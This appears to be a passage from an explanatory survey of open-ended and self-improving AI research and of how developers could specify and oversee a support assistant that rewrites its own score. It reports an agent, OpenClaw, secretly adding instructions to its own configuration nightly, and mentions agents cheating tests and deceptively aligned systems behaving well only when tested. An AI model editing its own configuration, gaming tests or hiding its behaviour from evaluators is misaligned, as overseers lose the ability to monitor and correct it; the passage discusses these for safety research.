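As evidence that systems whose objectives were found by search can be steered, Ecoffet and colleagues cite breeders who produced tame foxes within 30 generations. They add that a gap between what a search rewards and what the resulting agent pursues may be welcome, since much of what people value in human life goes beyond what evolution selected for. They make few firm recommendations because so little research existed when they wrote.

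Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue for building open-ended systems. They call a system open-ended for an observer if its products stay novel and learnable. Products are novel if there are always later ones that are harder to predict, and learnable if seeing more of the past ones improves the observer's predictions. They argue that an AI that surpasses people across many fields must make discoveries of this kind, and that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough.

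Their definition also gives a reason to care about human understanding, because a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from what it produces. Hughes and colleagues treat the ability to understand and guide a system as a minimum requirement for one worth building. But a system that fails this requirement can keep running, and people who can predict a system better may still not know whether its next product is harmful.

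Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the same definition but draw a more cautious conclusion. If a system's later products are always less predictable, a safety test passed today may not cover them. They cite a report that an agent called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file, and that nobody noticed the changed behaviour for two weeks. They want safety research to come before large-scale deployment, while Hughes and colleagues want the two kinds of research to proceed together.

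The disagreement is mostly about timing and how much to trust human guidance. Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can help find weaknesses in other models, and don't want to restrict development broadly. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which presents a self-improving system, expresses confidence that the work was never unsafe but says that scaled-up versions could be. Current objective searches are a milder case because nearly all keep a fixed outer score. The stronger worries apply mainly to level 4, where the score can change too.

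### Specification at level 4

Suppose the support assistant's developers let it replace the judge's rating with a score of its own. They could no longer describe its purpose by naming the quantity it maximizes, because that quantity might change. They could still specify its purpose in three other ways.

Constraints rule out certain results whatever the current score is. For example, the assistant must not tell a customer that a refund has gone through unless the payment database confirms it. A program can check this without a judge. Wahi recommends that such mechanical checks always override a language model's approval. But constraints only cover what somebody thought to forbid, and an assistant could satisfy all of them and still be useless.

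Oversight means that people can inspect a proposed score, refuse it and restore the old one. The part of the system that proposes a change shouldn't be able to approve or apply it. Reviewers also need time and some understanding of what they are approving, and both are harder to get if the system produces new scores quickly.

Behavioural tests describe acceptable conduct in particular situations. The developers could repeat the test of 100 questions about unreleased products whenever the score changes, because an earlier pass may no longer be valid. Wahi also plants test cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect result is a sign of cheating. A deceptively aligned system might still behave well whenever it recognised a test. The tests must also stay out of the search, because if their results help choose the next score, they become part of what the system optimizes.
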